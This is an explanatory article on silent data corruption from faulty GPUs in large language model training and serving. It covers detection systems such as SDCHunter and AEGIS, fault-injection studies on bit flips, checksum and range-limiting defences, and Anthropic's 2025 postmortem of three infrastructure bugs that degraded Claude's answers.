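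Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. It attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of that training to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives their share of all unexpected interruptions as 1.4%, which implies a total of a little over 400.

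Meta's cluster of 16,000 GPUs had six incidents in 54 days, or one every nine days. That is one incident per 144,000 days of GPU work (16,000 × 54 ÷ 6), so a single GPU would have one about every 400 years on average. Google estimated a similar rate, one event every week or two, when it trained its Gemini models on its own chips. Both companies could count only the incidents they noticed.

Meta also estimates that about one device in a thousand now has a fault that silently corrupts data. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs has a 0.8% chance of containing a defective one. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain 16 defective ones on average, with about a one in nine million chance of containing none.

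One defective GPU can affect the whole model because each update combines results from all the GPUs. At each training step, the GPUs process different examples and calculate gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. They then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy of the model.

Suppose 1,000 GPUs each compute a gradient of 0.01 for the same weight. If a fault changes one of these values to 0.011, the average becomes 0.010001, which hardly matters. If the fault changes it to 1,000, the average becomes about 1.01, roughly 100 times too large. A fault can also produce NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. Any average that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one faulty value can ruin the update for all 1,000 GPUs.

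### What 23 defective GPUs had in common

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment revealed a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of service, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use puts the circuits under electrical stress, which gradually changes their resistance until they make arithmetic errors.

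These percentages are rough, since 40% of 23 GPUs is about nine. They are also based on when someone noticed the first error, and a very rare fault could have been there from the start. The error rate of a defective GPU typically rose over time, which is better evidence of ageing.

Thirteen of the 23 defective GPUs were found because they disrupted a training run, and the symptoms looked like software bugs. In one case, a corrupted count made the program stop several operations later with an error about mismatched sizes, although the line of code named in the error was correct. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The loss, which measures the model's error on its training examples, jumped in six runs but not in two others. The jumps also came at different steps, whereas a bug in the code would usually cause them at the same step.

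Temperatures, clock speeds and error counts from error-correcting memory all looked normal on the defective GPUs, so the usual hardware alarms didn't help. Many faults also appeared only with particular operations or values. Zheng and colleagues tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication in six number formats. Each GPU failed in at least one format, but all four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats common in AI training, so a test that used only those two would have missed the defects.

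The faults also varied widely in frequency. When the researchers repeated the calculation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs got it wrong every time, while the rarest fault appeared in one in 100 million replays (10⁻⁶%). A fault that appears in a share p of replays will escape n replays with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3/p replays, or 300 for a fault that appears in 1% of replays and 300 million for the rarest one.

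A fixed-length stress test can't cover such a range. The study's three synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations instead of real training, found only 20%, 30% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs.

### Finding the faulty GPU by replay

ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, repeats the training steps that went wrong, with the same model and data, and compares the results from different GPUs. This works only if healthy GPUs produce identical bits. They normally don't, because rounding depends on the order of additions. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. ByteDance therefore keeps the order of calculations, the order of messages and the random choices the same in every run. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

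Large models don't fit on one GPU, so each copy occupies a group of GPUs that hold successive layers. SDCHunter uses these groups as follows:

1. After a crash or a jump in the loss, it divides the groups into two halves. Both halves start from the last checkpoint and repeat fewer than 100 steps with identical data.
2. Each group calculates short fingerprints of the numbers that it passes from one set of layers to the next. The fingerprints of matching groups should be identical.
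3. If two groups disagree and there is no majority, a third copy on spare healthy machines shows which one is wrong.
4. SDCHunter removes the suspicious group, and training resumes on the other machines within an hour.
5. In the second phase, the suspicious group and a healthy one repeat the faulty step. SDCHunter now compares all the intermediate results, and the first mismatch identifies the defective GPU.

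The second phase also takes less than an hour and doesn't delay training. Further replays then confirm the fault before a technician replaces anything.

Two phases are necessary because detailed checking is slow. The fingerprints in the first phase make a replay take about 4% longer, while fingerprints after every operation would make it take almost eight times as long. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. On two of the defective GPUs, it lowered the error rate, apparently by changing the timing of the calculations.

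By the time of publication, SDCHunter had handled 40 cases, which the paper calls incidents in some places and defective GPUs in others. Its reported 100% detection rate on real faults means little, because the comparison covers only defective GPUs that ByteDance had already confirmed, largely by using SDCHunter. When the researchers deliberately corrupted values during training, the system detected 91% of the faults.

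The rarest faults should also be difficult for SDCHunter to detect. If a fault appears in one step in 10,000, repeating 100 steps has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Replaying the exact data that caused the trouble presumably improves those odds, but a one-hour diagnosis still seems unlikely to work for all 40 cases. SDCHunter also starts only after somebody notices a problem, so it can't find corruption that causes no visible symptoms.

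### Checking the arithmetic during training

AEGIS, a second system in use at ByteDance, looks for errors while training continues. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe how it checks matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, with a checksum. A small example shows the method:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

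The rows of AB add up to 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15, gives the same totals without using AB: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose that a bit flip changes the 19 to 27 (10011 to 11011 in binary). The first row then adds to 49 instead of 41, which exposes the fault. The check would miss two errors that cancel out, such as 27 and 14 in place of 19 and 22, but this is unlikely by chance.

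The check adds little computation because its work grows more slowly with matrix size than the work of the multiplication does. Multiplying two 4,000 × 4,000 matrices by the standard method takes 4,000³ multiplications, while the second route to the row sums takes only 4,000². Both routes also need additions.

Rounding makes the comparison harder. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a row contains 4,096 results of around 300, rounding changes each by up to 1, and these errors typically add up to about 37. A fault that changes one result by 20 would be hard to distinguish from this rounding error. A lower alarm threshold would catch the fault but would also cause constant false alarms.

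AEGIS avoids most of this problem by adding up the row before the values are rounded to BF16. GPUs usually multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running totals in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, and round only the final result. Using the 32-bit totals reduces the rounding error in the example to a few units at most, so a fault of 20 would stand out. In the researchers' experiments, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for checksums of the rounded results to detect them at a comparable rate.

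Even a mismatch above the threshold may not mean a fault, so AEGIS saves the row concerned and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It reports a fault only if the two results differ. During training, the threshold doubles after a suspicious mismatch and falls again after a quiet period.

A similar check covers attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words. Attention takes weighted averages, with weights that add up to 1. When the GPU works backwards through attention during training, it splits each gradient among the words using the same weights, so the totals before and after the split should agree, apart from rounding. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 split a gradient of 10 into 7 and 3.

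AEGIS also checks calculations that training software already repeats. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the first and second results, which should be identical. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected in production, and checksums and related warnings found the other six.

Comparing the fingerprints of the two calculations can miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer each time, because the same GPU usually does both. The faults at ByteDance were rarely that consistent. On one defective GPU, the researchers trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Lei and colleagues call such faults permanent because they keep returning on the same GPU, though by the usual definition they are intermittent.

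### What AEGIS found in production

ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours, on training jobs with up to about 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS detected 18 incidents, which came from 13 defective GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss. If that ratio is typical, a system like SDCHunter, which relies on visible symptoms, will miss most incidents. Other checks later found one more defective GPU, whose fault lay in a part of the software that AEGIS doesn't cover.

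At a rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days. Meta's six incidents amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. AEGIS may simply have detected a larger share of incidents, but the companies also used different software and possibly different hardware. Incidents at ByteDance fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as the company removed the defective GPUs.

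AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%. To limit the slowdown, it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and attention operations. In tests with full checking, the slowdown was between 1% and 2.6%. Over 35 million GPU-hours, a 0.86% slowdown uses about 300,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 17,000 for each incident found. That equals 1.7 hours of training on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS therefore saves time overall if each incident would otherwise waste more than 1.7 hours, and engineers can spend days looking for a software bug when the fault is in the hardware.

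In one AEGIS incident, a single bit in memory changed between being written and being read, and the error-correcting memory reported no error. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out memory as a source of silent corruption in their cases because it has error correction, but this incident suggests that assumption isn't always safe.

### How many faults do offline tests catch?

The two ByteDance papers measured similarly low detection rates for tests on GPUs that are out of service. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests for hours on eight machines with known faults, and the tests caught only two, or 25%. Zheng and colleagues measured 20% to 37.5%. The papers seem to disagree because Lei and colleagues also cite a rate of about 70% from earlier work on a system called ByteRobust.

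Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to ByteDance's screening. The company tests every GPU before training, so the eight machines had already passed similar tests. If a test catches 70 of 100 defective GPUs, running it again on the other 30 will probably catch few of them, because their defects are the kind it tends to miss.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since the 70% also comes from production. The GPUs in the earlier work may have been screened less strictly, or their faults may have become more obvious before testing. Two out of eight is also a small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. All these rates depend on the mix of faults as well as the test, so a buyer can't treat any of them as a fixed property of the test.

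Intermittent faults can escape offline tests. A diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one ByteDance GPU, but after a restart the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected corruption on it again, and the tool reported the same fault.

### Meta's three ways of checking a fleet

Meta looks for silent corruption across all its data centres, including servers that don't run AI. It combines three methods:

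| Method | How it works | Time to cover all servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Runs targeted tests while a server is out of use for maintenance | 45 to 60 days |
| Ripple | Runs tests of milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work | Days |
| Hardware Sentinel | Runs no tests, but looks for processor cores on which programs fail unusually often | No test schedule |

A fault that Fleetscanner can detect will go unnoticed for 22 to 30 days on average. That is about half of the 54-day period in which Meta counted its six incidents. Ripple tests each server much more often, but its tests last only milliseconds, so they can try fewer operations and values. Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem at a cloud company, which can test servers only when no customer is using them. Some of its servers passed these tests, then failed them after a period of training.

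Meta says that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but doesn't explain what that figure measures. When Zheng and colleagues applied the method to ByteDance's GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones. Both results could be right, because a corrupted number probably crashes an ordinary program more often than it crashes a neural network.

When Meta suspects a fault in a training cluster, it can search for it by repeatedly halving the set of machines and repeating a short training run. Searching 16,000 GPUs this way takes 14 rounds. If the fault appears in only 90% of the rounds that should reveal it, the chance that all 14 rounds give the right result is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. Meta acknowledges that the method depends on reproducing the fault, which isn't always possible.

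### When corruption fades and when it damages the model

Ma and colleagues studied real faults on 15 servers that had failed the cloud company's tests. They trained identical models on a faulty and a healthy server at the same time, with software that gives identical results on healthy hardware. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss was almost the same on both servers, but the weights moved steadily apart.

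This drift in the weights isn't necessarily harmful, since a model with different weights can be just as good. The weights drifted about equally fast on most of the servers, even though some servers made errors far more often than others. The first error apparently pushes training onto a slightly different path, and training itself then widens the gap.

The researchers also trained an existing language model further on question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on the CosmosQA task, and the finished model got every question wrong, compared with 90.8% correct on the healthy server. On other servers, the loss jumped midway through training and the model had time to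 recover.

Simulated faults let researchers vary the error rate. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped a bit in the gradient calculation while training a small language model for 1,000 steps.

| Steps with a fault | Loss after training |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
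| Every step | 7.38 |

Only bit flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, measurably affected the loss. Errors did little lasting harm when the model was calculating its predictions but much more when it was calculating gradients, because gradients directly change the weights.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in 7,664 training runs of two small models. They simulated one defective GPU among 16, using error patterns from a circuit simulation of Nvidia's H100. Faults in up to 1% of steps did not measurably change the model's final quality, but faults in 5% or more could reduce it. Faults that began earlier in training did more harm, though they could also affect more steps.

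The two studies differ on which errors matter. In the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, errors in the predictions could be harmful, while errors in the weight gradients had little effect, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so there was no averaging across GPUs to dilute gradient errors. They also flipped one bit at a time, whereas the circuit simulation produced larger patterns of errors.

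The number format affects how a fault shows itself. These are the results of Tyagi and colleagues for the smaller model:

| Format | Final quality unchanged (within 1%) | Quality changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper ranks FP8, an 8-bit format, as the most resilient, but it bases that ranking on the quality of the models that finished training. FP8 also had the most crashes. A crash may still be better for an engineer than a slightly damaged model, because the damage isn't visible.

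Training software often checks for NaN and infinity, and skips the update when it finds one. In circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, these special values made up only 1.01% of all corrupted values, while about half of the corrupted values had become zero. The check may still catch more than 1.01% of faults, because each fault corrupted about 24,000 values on average, and a single NaN can be enough to raise an alarm. In AEGIS's production data, though, only three of 18 incidents caused any visible failure.

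Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates and repeating the step when one occurs. In runs of 10,000 steps, faults about once every 100 steps set their models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. When they repeated the flagged steps, the final loss was the same as without faults, and the monitoring slowed training by only about 1%. But they switched the fault off during each repetition. A defective GPU could make the same error again, so repeating the step on a different GPU would be safer.

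## Computing errors in language models that serve users

During a language model's training, a serious computing error can show up as a jump in the loss. This signal isn't available when the model serves users, because their questions don't come with the correct answers needed to calculate a loss.

Comparing a chatbot's answers doesn't help much in detecting hardware faults. Chatbots usually pick each word at random, using probabilities that the model calculates, so the same question can get two different answers on working hardware. Models also make mistakes without a hardware fault, so a user who spots one has no reason to suspect a chip.

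### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many language models store and process numbers in bfloat16 (BF16), a format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and seven fraction bits f. Except for a few special codes, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

For 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0. The table shows what happens to 0.5 when a single bit flips.

| Flipped bit | e | f | New value |
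|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 (binary 01111110) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 126 | 1 | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 126 | 64 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 126 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 (binary 01111111) | 0 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 (binary 11111110) | 0 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of the error from a flipped exponent bit depends on the direction of the flip. A change from 1 to 0 moves the number towards zero, so the error can't exceed the original value, but a change from 0 to 1 makes the number larger, with no such limit. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical model, so a flip there usually does great damage. In numbers from 1 up to 2, it produces infinity or NaN.

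Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits. The same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still a large error but far smaller.

### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

Suppose a layer's weighted sum has 4,096 inputs, one of which is 0.5 with a weight of 0.02, and the correct total is 3. If the lowest fraction bit of that input flips, the total rises by 0.00008. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 3 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding almost always removes the error. If the input's highest exponent bit flips instead, its product with the weight becomes 3.4 × 10³⁶, and the other 4,095 products no longer affect the total.

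Language models regularly divide the numbers that represent each word by their typical size (the root mean square), which can make an error less visible without repairing it. If one of 4,096 numbers has become 30,000 and the others are around 1, the root mean square is 30,000 / √4,096, or about 469. After the division, the wrong number is 64 and the others are around 0.002, so most of the information about the word is lost. Each layer also adds its results to those of earlier layers, which carries the original error forward.

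A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the earlier text and on intermediate results for that text, which the model keeps in a cache. If a fault makes the model write "12 × 4 = 46" while solving a maths problem, the remaining steps may follow correctly from 46, and the explanation will read smoothly.

A small computing error usually doesn't change the model's next word, because it can do so only if the top two candidates are almost tied or the random choice falls very close to the boundary between two candidates.

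A corrupted weight can do more harm than a corrupted intermediate result. The model uses an intermediate result for only one answer, but it keeps using a corrupted weight for every user until somebody reloads it.

### What the fault-injection studies found

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the data that GPU instructions were using. They tested six small models from the GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 4,000 runs per model and one to eight faults in each run. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% were abnormal with eight.

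That rise is about what independent faults would produce. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 86%. The result therefore gives no sign that faults make each other's effects worse.

"Abnormal" includes both crashes and silent errors, and crashes became more common than silent errors as the number of faults rose. The researchers counted any changed word as a silent error, even if the answer was correct. They examined 200 silent errors from single faults and attributed 89% to wrong numbers. In one case, a bit flip turned roughly 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from wrong memory addresses, for example when the GPU stored a correct result in the wrong place.

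Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how often models answered correctly instead. They flipped one bit per trial in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 sets of tasks, and repeated this ten times for each question. The flipped bit was in either an intermediate result (a computation fault) or a weight (a memory fault). The table shows the three models' average accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

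| Task and type of fault | No fault | While reading the prompt | At the first word | At a later word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, computation | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| BoolQ, memory | 83.7 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| HumanEval, computation | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval, memory | 42.4 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 41.9 |

BoolQ questions are yes/no questions, and the first word of a response is the answer, so later faults can't change the score. In longer answers, the first words influence the rest. The losses look small because most single bit flips do no harm. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the highest exponent bit, one model's BoolQ accuracy fell from 84% to 63%, whereas flips at any other position left it above 80%.

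They also found that models recovered best from flips in quantised integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16, but they make up a quarter of its bits rather than half, so a random flip is less likely to hit one.

The studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Huang and colleagues found that in one model, faults in the first 29 layers left accuracy on science questions at 81.3% to 82.2%, while faults in the last three lowered it to 80.2% to 80.4%. They suggest that later layers can correct an error if enough of them remain. Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of the larger Llama model was by far its most vulnerable, with an error rate of almost 30%. The teams used different models, faults and definitions of failure, so an operator can't rely on protecting the same few layers in every model.

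Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved competition maths problems or wrote code, and examined the wrong answers. They ran ten trials per setting. At low error rates, most wrong answers were fluent but contained faulty logic, such as contradictions or incorrect derivations. At higher rates, some maths answers mixed languages or stopped early, and at still higher rates the models produced meaningless strings of words. In the programming tasks, wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic up to about one flipped bit per billion, and were mostly meaningless text above that rate.

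A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so a rate of one flip per billion bits means about 112 flips. At the lowest rate in the study, one per trillion, the model would have a flip in about one trial in nine. Since these models also make logical mistakes on working hardware, the flips may not have caused some of the fluent wrong answers seen at very low rates.

### Injected faults and real faults

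The researchers caused these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often users receive corrupted answers. Wen and colleagues list typical rates of one flipped bit per trillion to one per 100 billion for error-corrected memory in data centres, but they tested rates up to one in 10,000. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their training experiments as stress tests, with more faults than have been reported in large training systems.

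AEGIS measured one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours in ByteDance's training. At that rate, a GPU that produced 1,000 answers an hour would have roughly one incident per 1.9 billion answers. There could be many more wrong answers than incidents, because one defective GPU or corrupted weight can affect many answers before anyone notices.

Engineers therefore need to know both how often faults occur and how much harm each one does. Researchers at Meta proposed a standard measure of the harm, the parameter vulnerability factor. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, define it as the probability that a corrupted parameter leads to an incorrect output. They calculate it as follows:

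1. Load a trained model and choose a part of it, such as one layer.
2. Flip a random bit in that part and run the model on a test input.
3. Repeat this N times with different flips and inputs.
4. Count the cases D in which a correct answer became wrong, and divide D by N.

Researchers ran a million error injections for each value in a model that predicts whether a user will click on something. One bit flip in the layers nearest the output made 0.4% of predictions wrong, and 128 flips made 40% wrong. In most of the model's large lookup tables, one flip made less than 0.0001% of predictions wrong, because each prediction uses only a few of the tables' entries.

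Jiao and colleagues report that Meta used the measure when it designed error protection for its own AI chip. Engineers can use it to place the most vulnerable parts of a model in the best-protected memory. But the measure assumes that a bit flip has already occurred in a particular part, so it doesn't account for random flips being more likely to hit large parts than small ones. The researchers also caution that their simulated faults may not match those of real hardware. For chatbots, somebody also has to decide what counts as an incorrect output, which is much harder for an essay than for a click prediction.

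### Defences and their blind spots

GPU memory typically stores 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. In the most common scheme, according to Ko and colleagues, these correct any single flipped bit, detect any two and detect about 99.6% of larger errors. A detected error that the memory can't correct stops the program, which delays the work but doesn't corrupt the answer. During Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run, this happened 72 times, an average of once every 18 hours. Error correction doesn't cover mistakes in the processor's arithmetic.

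Limiting the range of values can stop the most extreme errors, whatever their cause. A method called Ranger records the normal range of each layer's results and forces later results to stay within it. If the limit is 10, a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ becomes 10, which is still wrong but much less harmful. The method misses errors that stay within the normal range, such as a change from 0.5 to −0.5.

Ko and colleagues propose building a similar idea into the memory. Their design uses the 16 check bits to protect the approximate size of each number instead of every bit. In one example, the memory substitutes 0.5 for any damaged number that was originally smaller than 2. In simulations, this kept a small Llama model working with up to one flipped bit per million, while a single flip could ruin the unprotected model. The design needs no extra memory, but it requires new memory controllers and leaves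 small errors that ordinary error correction would repair exactly.

A runtime monitor can look for unusual patterns in a model's intermediate results. Meta reports that its monitor, Dr. DNA, detected an average of 95% of silent errors across ten models and added less than 2.5% to the response time. The models Meta names process images, so the figures may not apply to chatbots.

The checksums that AEGIS uses in training also work when a model answers users. To reduce computation, Huang and colleagues propose checking only the multiplications where errors do the most damage. In their tests, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while checking about 31% of the multiplication work. They estimated the added computation from the number of operations and did not measure the delay. *V-ABFT* (2026) recommends setting the alarm threshold to catch errors in a number's exponent and tolerate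 small errors in its fraction.

Checksums can miss a weight that was corrupted before the multiplication, because both ways of calculating the total use the wrong value and give the same result. An operator could avoid this by calculating the weights' part of the checksum in advance from a clean copy, since the weights aren't supposed to change while the model serves users. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) describes a way to locate corrupted weights by comparing a model's internal results with those of a clean copy, and another that works without one. A company that runs its own model will normally have a clean copy and can simply reload it.

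Running every request twice would roughly double the computation. Huang and colleagues therefore duplicate only the calculation of the first word. If the two results differ, the system discards them and starts again. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults in their tests and increased the wait for the first word by 3.37%. But both calculations use the same cached results from the prompt, so an error in the cache can produce the same wrong word twice. A GPU with a permanent fault may also repeat its error, and the method doesn't check later words. The method is easiest to use when the model always picks the most probable word, because otherwise two correct calculations can produce different words.

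A number format that tolerates faults better may still lower overall accuracy. When Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer to 8-bit integers, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 79.35% to 81.74% with a fault but fell from 84.00% to 82.93% without one. On these figures, the change would raise overall accuracy only if faults affected more than about 31% of answers.

Fixed test prompts with known outputs are the closest equivalent to a sensor's self-test. An operator turns off the random choice of words, sends a stored prompt to each server and compares the result with the expected one. One test per 1,000 user requests adds about 0.1% to the workload if the test prompts are about as long as users' prompts. But a server may process several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can affect the rounding. The operator has to fix that order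 or allow small differences.

Like replays in training, these tests can miss rare faults. If a fault spoils one answer in 10,000, a system running 1,000 tests a day needs a month to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The tests will also miss a fault if their prompts never trigger the faulty calculation.

### How three faults escaped Anthropic's evaluations

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to three software and configuration faults in the company's infrastructure. None involved worn or defective chips, but they show how hard it is to notice when a model's answers get worse.

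| Fault | Start | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts | New routing from September 4 |
| Wrong configuration of servers with Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Models sometimes chose very unlikely words, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer | Reversed on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both) | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Reversed on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

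The compiler bug arose because Anthropic's models calculated word probabilities in bfloat16, while the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, carried out some steps in a 32-bit format. If two words have probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4000, the 32-bit format ranks the first word higher, but bfloat16 rounds both to about 0.4004. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different words as most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable word from the options.

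In August, Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround it had added in December 2024. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. The bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, much as it might on a GPU with an intermittent fault.

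Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check samples, and releases changes to a small group first. The company says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random variation in test scores can easily hide such a fault. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when requests are misrouted. The average score then falls by only 0.08 percentage points, while chance alone moves the score on 1,000 questions by about 1.3 points. The evaluation would need more than two million questions to show the drop clearly. Even in the worst hour, on August 31, when the error affected 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

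Misrouting affected some users much more than average, because after one misrouted request, a user's next requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

User complaints led to the discovery. They began in early August, but Anthropic could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in feedback at first and didn't investigate until late August. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

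Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable words. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. This last change matters most for the routing error, because an evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect misrouted requests.

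Once somebody suspects an error, a correct version of the software can help find it. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the intermediate results of a suspect program with those of a reference program. When tested on real silent errors in software that serves language models, the system identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases. It also found four new errors, which the software's developers confirmed. Anthropic had a similar reference for its compiler bug, because the code that failed on TPU chips gave correct results on ordinary processors.
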